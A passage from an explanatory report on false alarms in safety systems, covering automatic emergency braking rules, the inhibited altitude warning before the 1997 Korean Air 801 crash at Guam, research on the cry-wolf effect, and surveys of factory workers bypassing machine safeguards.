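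US police record about 1.7 million rear-end crashes a year among about 280 million vehicles, so roughly six vehicles in a thousand run into another each year. By this rough estimate, the three million Hondas would cause about 18,000 such crashes a year without AEB, and halving that would prevent 9,000. Even if false braking had caused 20 times the 47 crashes alleged, the total would be under 1,000, spread over several years.

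The comparison is somewhat unfair to the critics, because a study of cars that hit the vehicle in front leaves out cars that were hit from behind after braking for no reason. It also counts all rear-end crashes equally, though many of the prevented ones would have been minor. Still, false braking would cancel the benefit only if it caused far more crashes than anyone has reported. Even if the systems prevent crashes on average, one model may have a fault that its maker should fix.

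The benefit is smaller and less reliable for pedestrians. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night.

### Rules against braking too little and too much

For most of the past decade, US carmakers installed AEB under a voluntary 2016 commitment with low performance requirements. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, but a car that only has to meet that standard can brake very late, so its maker has little reason to risk false alarms.

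Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is far stricter. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

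The standard also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h (50 mph). In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver in either test.

That limit allows a noticeable jolt. Some of the Tesla complaints would have fallen within it had they concerned emergency braking, since losing 10 mph over three seconds takes a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². Losing 20 mph in one second takes 8.9 m/s² and would fail. The larger weakness is that the tests cover only two of the thousands of situations a car meets. A system that braked for one bridge in a thousand, or for shadows, could pass both. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it acknowledged that they set only a baseline and could not eliminate false activations. In practice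 the agency relies on its power to investigate defects, which works only after drivers have complained.

UN Regulation 152, which Europe, Japan and many other countries apply to passenger cars, has less demanding braking requirements. The system must work from 10 to 60 km/h and avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h. At those speeds it can usually wait to brake until the driver could no longer steer clear. The regulation has no equivalent of the 0.25 g limit. Instead, the maker must satisfy the approval authority that its design minimises unnecessary warnings and avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent. Regulation 131, an older UN rule for lorries and buses, does include a track test, in which the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart and must neither warn nor brake.

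#### Industry's objection and the delay to 2031

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, argued in 2024 that cars built to FMVSS 127 would brake much earlier than drivers expect, and that other cars would run into them. The steering calculation supports the claim about early braking. At 62 mph, a car that must avoid all contact has to brake about 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. Whether this leads to many more crashes has to be tested, and depends on how well the software can tell that a driver is about to steer.

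NHTSA replied that the standard was demanding but practicable. In its tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided the vehicle ahead in every scenario. This result from one car shows that the braking is possible, but not how often the car would brake needlessly in a million miles of ordinary driving. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rules for warning signals, corrected one pedestrian test and rejected the industry's other requests. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

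The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the standard in court in January 2025. A few weeks later, the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) also delayed the effective date of the November amendments. The deadline for carmakers stayed at September 2029.

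On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move that deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cars from model year 2025 still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's evidence for the delay therefore concerns missed hazards, and it is only now asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 date remains in force until the agency adopts the proposal.

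Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the delay was unnecessary and would endanger road users. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the government was speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The agency estimated that a two-year delay could lead to about 720 deaths if no carmaker improved its systems before it had to. The real figure would be lower because many carmakers are already improving them. It would be lower still if the extra time prevented widespread false braking, but nobody has published an estimate of that effect.

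### How many drivers turn it off

IIHS researchers checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars from nine brands that owners had brought to dealers for servicing (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018, *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*). Front crash prevention, which includes collision warnings and AEB, was on in 93% of them. Systems that warn drivers or steer when the car drifts out of its lane were on in only 51%.

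False alarms alone can't easily explain this gap. A lane warning often detects what it was designed to detect, a wheel crossing a line with the indicator off. The driver may have crossed on purpose to give a cyclist more room, or not bothered to signal on an empty road. These nuisance alarms can happen several times on one journey, whereas most drivers rarely experience emergency braking.

The form of the warning matters too. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, collected data from nearly 2,000 General Motors cars. Drivers whose cars beeped had the lane warning off 71% of the time, compared with 38% for drivers whose seats vibrated. The cars differed in other ways, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. A vibrating seat doesn't make lane detection more accurate, but unlike a beep,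 it doesn't alert passengers to the driver's mistake.

Carmakers have since made lane systems less intrusive, and in a later IIHS survey they were switched on in nearly nine out of ten cars. This is encouraging for designers because no rule required drivers to start using the systems again. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from gentler alerts.

Dealership counts can miss owners who turn a system off on every trip, though, if it comes back on whenever the car starts. This matters particularly for the speed warnings that the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024. They may sound when the car has misread a sign, which is a false alarm, or when the driver is slightly over the limit and doesn't want a warning. Drivers can silence them, but only until the next start. In an IIHS survey of about 1,800 US drivers, more than 60%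 said they would accept a warning when they exceeded the limit, but they may feel differently after hearing it for a month.

Regulators disagree about whether drivers should be able to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB). UN Regulation 152 lets carmakers provide a way to turn it off, but doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on at the next start. The US standard, FMVSS 127, bans controls whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. The ban protects people who would switch the system off in irritation and forget to turn it back on. But an owner whose car keeps braking for the same bridge would have to wait for the maker to fix it, and many Honda owners said their dealers had told them nothing was wrong.

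## The Guam altitude warning and experiments on how people treat false alarms

The FAA suppressed an altitude warning across almost all the airspace around Guam International Airport because controllers were getting too many unneeded alerts, whereas a driver fed up with phantom braking can switch off the system in one car. The warning was still off in the early hours of 6 August 1997, when Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, descended too soon in the dark and hit high ground about three nautical miles from the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. One of the 26 survivors died two months later, too late to count in the official total, according to an NTSB letter.

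### The inhibited warning

The minimum safe altitude warning is a program that runs on air traffic control computers. It compares the altitude that each aircraft's transponder transmits with a stored map of the terrain. If an aircraft is too low for its position, or the program predicts that it soon will be, a warning appears on the controller's screen and an alarm sounds. On the final approach, where aircraft have to fly low, the program can use a sloping limit just below the normal descent path. Pilots don't receive the warning, so a controller has to relay it by radio.

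According to the NTSB, Guam's system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles (102 km). In 1993 FAA technicians prepared new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left only a ring one nautical mile wide at the outer edge, less than 4% of the original area. FAA rules allowed staff to inhibit the warning temporarily if it interfered with operational priorities, and asked them to send a brief written report when they did.

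NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the change as a stopgap that local, regional and technical staff agreed to use until they could find a better way to reduce nuisance alerts. No document records the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995 and was still in place two and a half years later. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 listed the inhibition only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. The next software version, in 1996, had the same setting, and an evaluation four months before the crash didn't mention it.

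After the crash, investigators and FAA staff simulated the flight with the original settings. The alarm would have sounded as the aircraft passed 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. By then the crew were talking to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The radar controller would have had to alert the tower controller, who would then have radioed the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

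Another version of the warning was working that night, on the radar display for aircraft en route between airports. It used a single altitude limit for the whole approach and made no sound. Its warning appeared about six seconds before impact, but the controller was no longer watching the flight. He was covering three radar positions while a colleague was on a break, and told investigators that other duties had kept him busy. The recordings show no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until well after it. The NTSB thought that if he had kept watching, he might have noticed the descent on his radar even without an alarm.

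The NTSB gave most of the blame to the crew. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and his colleagues' failure to check his actions. The captain's fatigue and the airline's poor training contributed to those failures. The NTSB separately listed the inhibited warning, together with the FAA's poor management of the warning system, as a contributing factor.

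The cockpit also had a ground-proximity alarm. When it warned that the plane was descending too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". If the captain had started to climb when an automated callout sounded 12 seconds before impact, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The NTSB linked his failure to react to fatigue and did not suggest that earlier false alarms had taught the crew to ignore the system.

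The FAA restored the Guam warning 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to produce fewer unneeded alerts. It then checked all 193 sites that had the warning. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar, and a test flight at Florence, South Carolina, revealed another area where the warning was inhibited without the FAA's knowledge.

Even with the new settings, Guam's controllers had about 18 nuisance alerts a day, a rate that would have produced roughly 16,000 in the two and a half years before the crash. The NTSB's conclusion therefore depends on the controller acting promptly on one more alert after thousands of nuisance alerts.

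### The cry-wolf effect

People who have had many false alarms often respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), an early book on the effect, describes experiments in which Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and studied how a threat that was not carried out changed their reaction to the next. In some experiments, the volunteers received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz reports that most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, even though they could have waited for the later ones.

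A controller responding to alerts has less reason to be afraid, but has other work to do. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied this situation by giving 138 students a task that demanded concentration and coordination while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all of them or none.

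Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who answers 25 of the 100 at random will respond to about six true alarms and 19 false ones, and miss the other 19 true ones. By the cost rule, answering every alarm is better if a miss is more than three times as bad as an unneeded response, and answering none is better if it is less. Matching makes more sense if responding is harder at some times than at others, for instance if the person answers only when the other task is quiet.

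How fast people respond to alarms may change more abruptly than how often they respond. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, described in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the term "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation. They named false alarms as a common cause and pointed out that designers often set thresholds without considering the base rate. The term covers both a controller who ignores an alert and an agency that suppresses it. Suppression is more drastic, because a controller who answers one alert in ten might still answer a real one.

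### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting as if there is a danger when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" to mean acting as if there is none when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. If a smoke detector often goes off over burnt toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason to doubt the alarm, but no reason to check the house for fire while it is silent.

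Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other three groups each had a different automated aid. One aid was always right, one raised false alarms and one missed failures. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

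The table shows how quickly the students responded to a true alarm (or to a failure, if they had no aid) and how well they distinguished failures from normal readings (d′).

| Aid | Mistakes in 80 trials | Response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 missed failures | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

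Students with the false-alarm-prone aid confirmed 93% of its true alarms, but took nearly twice as long as students with no aid, presumably because they were checking the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of its false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms almost instantly and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms also reduced reliance. While the aid was silent, students in the false-alarm group tracked the ball worse than those with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. One possible explanation, according to Dixon and colleagues, is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. An earlier eye-tracking study of simulated drone flight by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect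 Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, similarly found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

On these figures, false alarms did more damage than an equal number of misses. But each group had only about eight students, and the difference in tracking between the two unreliable aids could easily have been due to chance. The experiment also didn't reproduce the harm a miss can do, since a missed altitude warning can kill everyone on an aircraft and a student who overlooked a failure only saw the screen flash red.

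Moving an alarm's threshold doesn't trade misses for false alarms one for one, either. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, changed the threshold of a traffic alert while student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but tracked better, probably because a more sensitive alert misses less, so they could spend less time looking for other aircraft. Dixon and colleagues found the opposite for tracking, but with a less realistic change to the alarm.

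Wickens and Dixon also combined results from 20 studies to estimate the reliability below which an aid is worse than none, and put it at about 70%. The gauge experiment, whose aids were 60% reliable, fits this estimate reasonably well. The students' average d′ was lower with either kind of aid than with no aid, although for the miss-prone aid the difference was small enough to be chance.

The 70% figure is hard to apply to rare dangers. It is the share of all judgments that are right, and it comes from experiments in which failures often occur in as many as half the trials. Real dangers are so rare that a monitor that never sounds is right almost every time, as with the hypothetical fleet of cars, so even Guam's inhibited system would have scored well above 70%.

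### What controllers do with real alerts

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from controllers at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, and how long that took. Overall, 47% were false. Where false alerts were more common, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered, and aircraft were no more likely to come closer together than the rules allow.

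The controllers had often acted before the alert came. They saw the same radar data that the software used and were already looking for conflicts, so the alerts were mostly redundant. A student who has to read a difficult gauge while managing a joystick depends much more on the alarm.

The share of true alerts, 53%, was also above the 39% at which people in Getty's experiment still responded quickly, so the two results may not conflict. Comparing facilities also can't show what would happen to one group of controllers if their false-alert rate doubled. Controllers with the most false alerts may have had more experience of them, or better ways of telling which alerts mattered.

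Other alerts are much less accurate. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated the share of unneeded alerts at US facilities.

| Facility | Unneeded conflict alerts | Unneeded altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| En route | 62% | 91% |
| Terminal, around airports | 44% | 61% |

These estimates are based partly on how often controllers responded and how long each alert lasted. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore count as a nuisance, so the true shares of nuisance alerts may be somewhat lower. The figures are still a reason to be cautious about applying the conflict-alert results to altitude warnings like Guam's.

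*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a more extreme case from a control centre in West Africa. In 11 months its system produced 315 conflict alerts, about one a day, and experts judged 313 of them false. According to the paper, controllers might start to disregard alerts in such a system, and might also disregard other alarms that use the same sound, including the altitude warning. Dixon and colleagues' experiment suggests how this distrust might spread, since false alarms also made students trust the aid less when it was silent.

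Controllers in the 2009 study often anticipated alerts, but the controller at Guam was not watching flight 801, so the alarm alone would have had to get his attention. He had no other traffic in the last 21 seconds, though, and a display beside him showed the aircraft's position and altitude. If he had looked, he could have confirmed the warning almost at once.

### Letting people check an alarm

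In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check an alarm affects people's response to it. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while working on one or two other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants couldn't verify the alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most participants left many alarms unanswered.

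In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data before they decided, although this took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect shrank greatly. Making the check take more effort made no difference in the third experiment, but the workload from an extra task did affect the result in the fourth. A check that works on a quiet shift may therefore be less useful on a busy one, and an unusual event can easily trigger an alarm and create extra work at the same time.

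Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier review by Bliss, which found that the all-or-nothing pattern was also less common when people could check alarms. At most 12% of people answered every alarm or none in studies that allowed checking, compared with up to 52% in studies that didn't.

For machines, this remedy depends on the time available. A technician who gets an alarm from a stationary robot arm can look through its camera before restarting it. A driver whose car starts to brake 1.5 seconds before a possible crash has no time to check, so the system has to act by itself, and the driver can only decide whether to trust it next time.

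### Graded alarms and explanations

A graded alarm has two or more levels, so people can take the strongest warnings seriously even if they doubt the weaker ones. In a hypothetical example, 25 of 100 alarms are true. The system marks 20 alarms red, of which 16 are true, and 80 amber, of which nine are true. If people respond to each level as often as its alarms are true, they answer 16 red alarms and nine amber ones. They would also answer 25 alarms if there were only one level, but with two levels they catch about 14 real dangers instead of six.

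The gain comes entirely from the red alarms. People who match in this way catch only one of the nine dangers behind an amber alarm, compared with about two under a single alarm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which dangers get an amber alarm. If they develop slowly, a red alarm may follow in time. But Breznitz's volunteers mostly acted on the first warning, so a designer can't assume that someone who ignores an amber alarm will respond when it turns red.

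Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested alarms that used colour or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a danger was. People used the extra information in their decisions and divided their attention better between a tracking task and a monitoring task. The graded alarms did not necessarily make the work more demanding. But Wickens and Colcombe found that three alert levels in their traffic display were no better than two.

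Both results could be right. A second alarm level helps if it separates alarms that need an immediate response from those that can wait. A third adds little if the person can still only act or carry on. The levels also have to reflect real differences in the evidence. If the software can't distinguish a low aircraft that is in danger from one that isn't, it will assign both the same level, and changing the colour of that level won't help the controller.

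Explaining a warning or an automatic action can give people something to check. Breznitz tried to restore a warning's credibility by explaining why earlier alarms had been false. In a driving-simulator study of a car that braked automatically, Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) tested messages given just before the car acted. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but made drivers feel more negative.

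The study did not test whether explanations would maintain drivers' trust through months of false alarms. An explanation may help with a nuisance alarm, because a driver who hears "Car turning ahead" can see what the system reacted to and why it was cautious. But it may reduce trust when the alarm is false, because a driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" on an empty road knows at once that the car is wrong.

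## Factory machines and robots: why safeguards get bypassed

At Guam, technicians switched off a warning meant for controllers. On a factory floor, the machine's operator is usually the person who bypasses a safeguard. Most of the stops that operators want to avoid are triggered correctly, by an open gate or a hand in the light beam. German accident insurers have surveyed how often operators bypass safeguards and why. Under the standard for machine gates, a strong temptation to bypass is now a problem for the designer to address.

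### How a guarded machine stops

An interlock is a device that links a gate or door to the machine's controls. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024) describes interlocks that prevent the dangerous parts from running until the gate is closed and trigger a stop if it is opened while they are running. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams across an opening, triggers the same stop when something interrupts a beam.

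A machine has to stop before a person reaches it. *Design and selection of interlocking devices in accordance with EN ISO 14119* (Görnemann, 2016) explains that the stopping time therefore determines how far the gate must be from the danger. If a machine takes half a second to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the gate has to be at least 0.8 m away. Where there isn't enough room, designers add a lock that keeps the gate shut until the machine has stopped moving. The operator then has to wait for a heavy spindle to stop turning before every intervention.

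In a hypothetical example, a robot welds one part a minute. A worker opens the gate and frees a jammed part in 30 seconds. She then spends 90 seconds closing the gate, checking that nobody is inside, resetting the controls and sending the robot back to its starting position. The robot welds two fewer parts because of the stop, and a third is scrapped if the robot was halfway through a weld. With 15 such stops in an eight-hour shift, restarting alone takes over 22 minutes, or nearly 5% of the shift. Some robots can stop with their motors still powered and monitored, so they can resume where they left off.

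The stop is necessary if the worker opens the gate to reach in, but it is a nuisance stop if she only wants to look at a weld from two metres away. Faulty switches also cause false alarms. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists false triggering, poor reliability, convenience and higher output among the common excuses for bypassing interlocks.

### The 2006 survey

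The usual baseline is *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study by HVBG, a federation of accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. It combined two surveys. In the first, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists, estimated how common bypassing was in metalworking firms. In the second, inspectors recorded 202 cases, filling in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out.

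In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the 940 respondents estimated that on average 37% of protective devices were bypassed, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. These are all informed guesses, since counting devices in some 133,000 metalworking firms would have been impractical.

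Respondents also attributed about a quarter of accidents to bypassing. *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* cites a lower share, about 12%, from an analysis of 100 accident reports in another country, Britain. Of the 202 machines in the German case survey, 27 had been involved in an accident and 13 in a near miss, but bypassing was not necessarily the cause. We cannot tell how much bypassing raised the risk without accident figures for similar machines with working safeguards.

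When asked why people bypass safeguards, respondents most often mentioned time. Faster work made up 22% of the reasons, time or performance pressure 14%, and higher production 7%. For the 202 machines, about a quarter of the reported benefits to the operator were speed or productivity, and a similar share were a better view of the work. In about 9% of cases, the job required the bypass.

Bypassing a safeguard took 12 minutes on average. If the bypass saves 90 seconds per stop, as it might in the welding example, the operator recovers that time after eight stops. Operators who had disabled a safeguard for a particular task left it disabled during normal automatic running in 69% of cases.

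### Newer figures

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, of 839 people, most of them safety professionals.

| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Unit | Protective devices | Machines |
| Bypassed permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Bypassed temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

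The lower total does not necessarily mean that bypassing has declined. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier study, respondents estimated that 39.6% of machines were bypassed. A machine with several protective devices counts as bypassed even if only one is disabled, so the share of devices bypassed could still be lower than in 2006. Of the respondents, 57% thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years. DGUV recruited them partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people who already considered bypassing a problem.

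People most often bypass safeguards when finding and clearing faults (named by 63%), setting up the machine (52%) and repairing it (51%). A quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing at a company where they worked or advised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing and cites the same survey for this figure. But the survey asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so the annual total must depend on further assumptions.

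How often people bypass a safeguard also depends on its type. About 45% of respondents said that people bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, frequently or permanently. Only 15% said so of light curtains, pressure mats and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to convenience, since an operator can load a part through a light curtain without opening anything. These devices can also be harder to bypass, which may explain part of the difference.

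### The incentive to bypass as a design fault

ISO 14119 has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to bypass an interlock. As Görnemann describes the 2013 edition, the designer first takes basic measures that make bypassing harder, then assesses how strong the motivation is, and adds further measures if it is still high. The assessment method comes from IFA, DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, and appears in an informative annex to the standard, so designers need not use it. IFA's *A new app* (2018) takes the stricter position that a machine with a high incentive to bypass its safeguards is unsafe and that no one should put it into service.

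The assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its safeguards and every task that people do in the protected area. For each task, the assessor checks whether the mode permits it, whether someone can do it with the safeguard working, and what they would gain from a bypass. *MaSeM*, DGUV's free web tool for the assessment, includes higher output and a better view as examples of gains. Even a small gain counts as an incentive. If the mode doesn't permit a necessary task, or the safeguard makes it impossible, the machine fails the assessment even if the other gains are small.

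A computer-controlled lathe spins a metal part against a cutting tool. To find the part's exact position, the operator brings the tool lightly against it as it spins, which is called "touching off". Apfeld and colleagues found that some lathes turned too slowly for this in set-up mode, so operators did it in automatic mode with the safeguard bypassed. The table applies the method to a hypothetical lathe with this fault.

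| Task | Mode | Permitted in this mode? | Possible with the safeguard working? | Gain from a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a batch of parts | Automatic | Yes | Yes | Better view |
| Measuring a part between cuts | Automatic | Yes | Yes, once the spindle has stopped | Shorter wait |
| Touching off the tool | Set-up | Yes | No, the spindle is too slow | The operator can do the job |

The lathe fails on the third row alone. A warning label would not help, because the operator would still have to touch off the tool. Otto's (2019) checklist for companies, *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, suggests a probe that finds the zero position, which would make that task unnecessary. For the first row, the maker could provide a camera or a better window. The wait in the second row is harder to eliminate, but a stronger spindle brake would shorten it.

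The maker could also allow a higher speed in set-up mode. This makes an accident with the door open more dangerous, but may still reduce the overall risk if operators bypass the safeguard less often. As an invented example, suppose a strict safeguard prevents 95% of injuries when it is working, but operators bypass it 37% of the time, so it prevents about 60% of injuries overall. A more permissive safeguard that prevents only 80% when working, but that operators bypass 5% of the time, prevents 76%. A designer would need good evidence that operators would bypass the safeguard less often before accepting the extra danger.

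### Robots that share space with people

Some robots work without a fence, so their controls have to stop them automatically when a person is too close or a contact is too hard. Robot makers call this a protective stop. ISO published detailed guidance in 2016 as a technical specification, TS 15066, and incorporated it into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

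One method keeps a minimum distance between person and robot. In simplified form, the distance is:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to brake and d_s the distance it travels while braking. C is an allowance for reach and measurement error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes evenly in 0.4 seconds and C is 0.2 m, the robot must stop if anyone comes within 1.3 m. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes in half the time, the distance falls to about 0.8 m.

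The effect on output depends on how often people pass. If 60 people an hour walk along an aisle one metre from this robot, and each causes a five-second stop, the robot loses 8.3% of its working time to nuisance stops. Running permanently at half speed would prevent these stops, but if movement makes up half of each work cycle, output would fall by a third. If the robot instead slows to half speed only while someone is near, for eight seconds per person, it loses about 4.4% of its output. This graded fallback needs a sensor that detects people early enough for the robot to slow down before they come within 1.3 m.

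The second method allows contact but limits its force and pressure, with different limits for each part of the body. For a hand trapped against a surface, TS 15066 gives a maximum force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. It allows twice that for a brief knock if the hand is free to move away. Engineers also have to consider the shape of the gripper and the part it holds, because a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a much lower force.

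Many such robots estimate contact force by comparing the effort in their joints with the effort the movement should take. That calculation depends on the payload setting, which is the weight the installer has entered for the robot's load. If the setting is 2 kg too low, the robot registers about 20 newtons of unexplained downward force even when nothing is touching it, and about 30 newtons when accelerating upwards at 5 m/s². With a threshold of 100 newtons, this error makes a stiff cable or a sudden change of direction more likely to cause a false alarm.

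The same error can also make the robot stop too late. If the arm presses down on someone's hand, the hand pushes back up and partly cancels the unexplained weight. The robot would then register 100 newtons only when the real force had reached 120.

A wrong speed setting causes a different kind of unneeded stop. If a program moves the arm faster than the configured safety limit, the robot stops for a real violation, but the stop is a nuisance when nobody is nearby. Correcting the settings fixes either fault. Raising the force or speed limit until the stops cease weakens the safeguard, even though every device is still connected.

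The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 applies to the whole installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the layout. An arm with low force limits can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife, so the standard now refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. The revision also makes the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

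### Worker misconduct or poor design

Some evidence supports blaming operators. In the 2006 study, on a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger created by the bypass at 4.2 on average, while operators rated it at 2.5. Nearly a third of the operators regarded the safeguard as harassment and thought the machine did not need one. Some complaints were also doubtful. Operators of machining centres often said the guard blocked their view, but the researchers noted that coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even with the door open.

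The evidence for poor design is stronger. Of 100 machines whose safeguards were bypassed in automatic mode, 60 had no safe way to do the manual work required. For special modes such as set-up, the figure was 63 of 82. More than half of these machines were fairly new, built within about ten years of the survey. The other 40 machines had a safe method in automatic mode, but the safeguard slowed the work on seven of 12 lathes and milling machines in that group.

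Bypassing is concentrated in clearing faults, setting up and repairs, when people need to be close to a machine that may have to move. This suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause, since careless bypassing should be spread fairly evenly across tasks.

Production pressure helps explain why firms leave such problems unsolved. In the 2006 study, nearly 60% of the case reports described companies that tolerated bypassing, and 14% described companies that expected operators to do it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how. According to SHP Online, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found that bypassing often recurs within the same organisations, which also suggests a cause beyond individual workers.

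In the newer survey, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines where managers tolerated it and 22.9% where they did not. Accidents caused by bypassing were about twice as common where managers tolerated it, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%. DGUV attributes this to the managers' influence. But it measured tolerance by asking whether a superior had known about a bypass, and managers often learn of one because someone has been hurt, which may explain some of the difference in accidents. The 22.9% rate also suggests that strict managers can't solve the problem alone if the machine is badly designed.

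Otto concludes that blaming people is rarely useful, because they bypass a device only if it obstructs their work. This is a little too generous to operators, who can find even a reasonable safeguard obstructive. Still, retraining one operator will do little if the next has the same jam to clear and the same production target.

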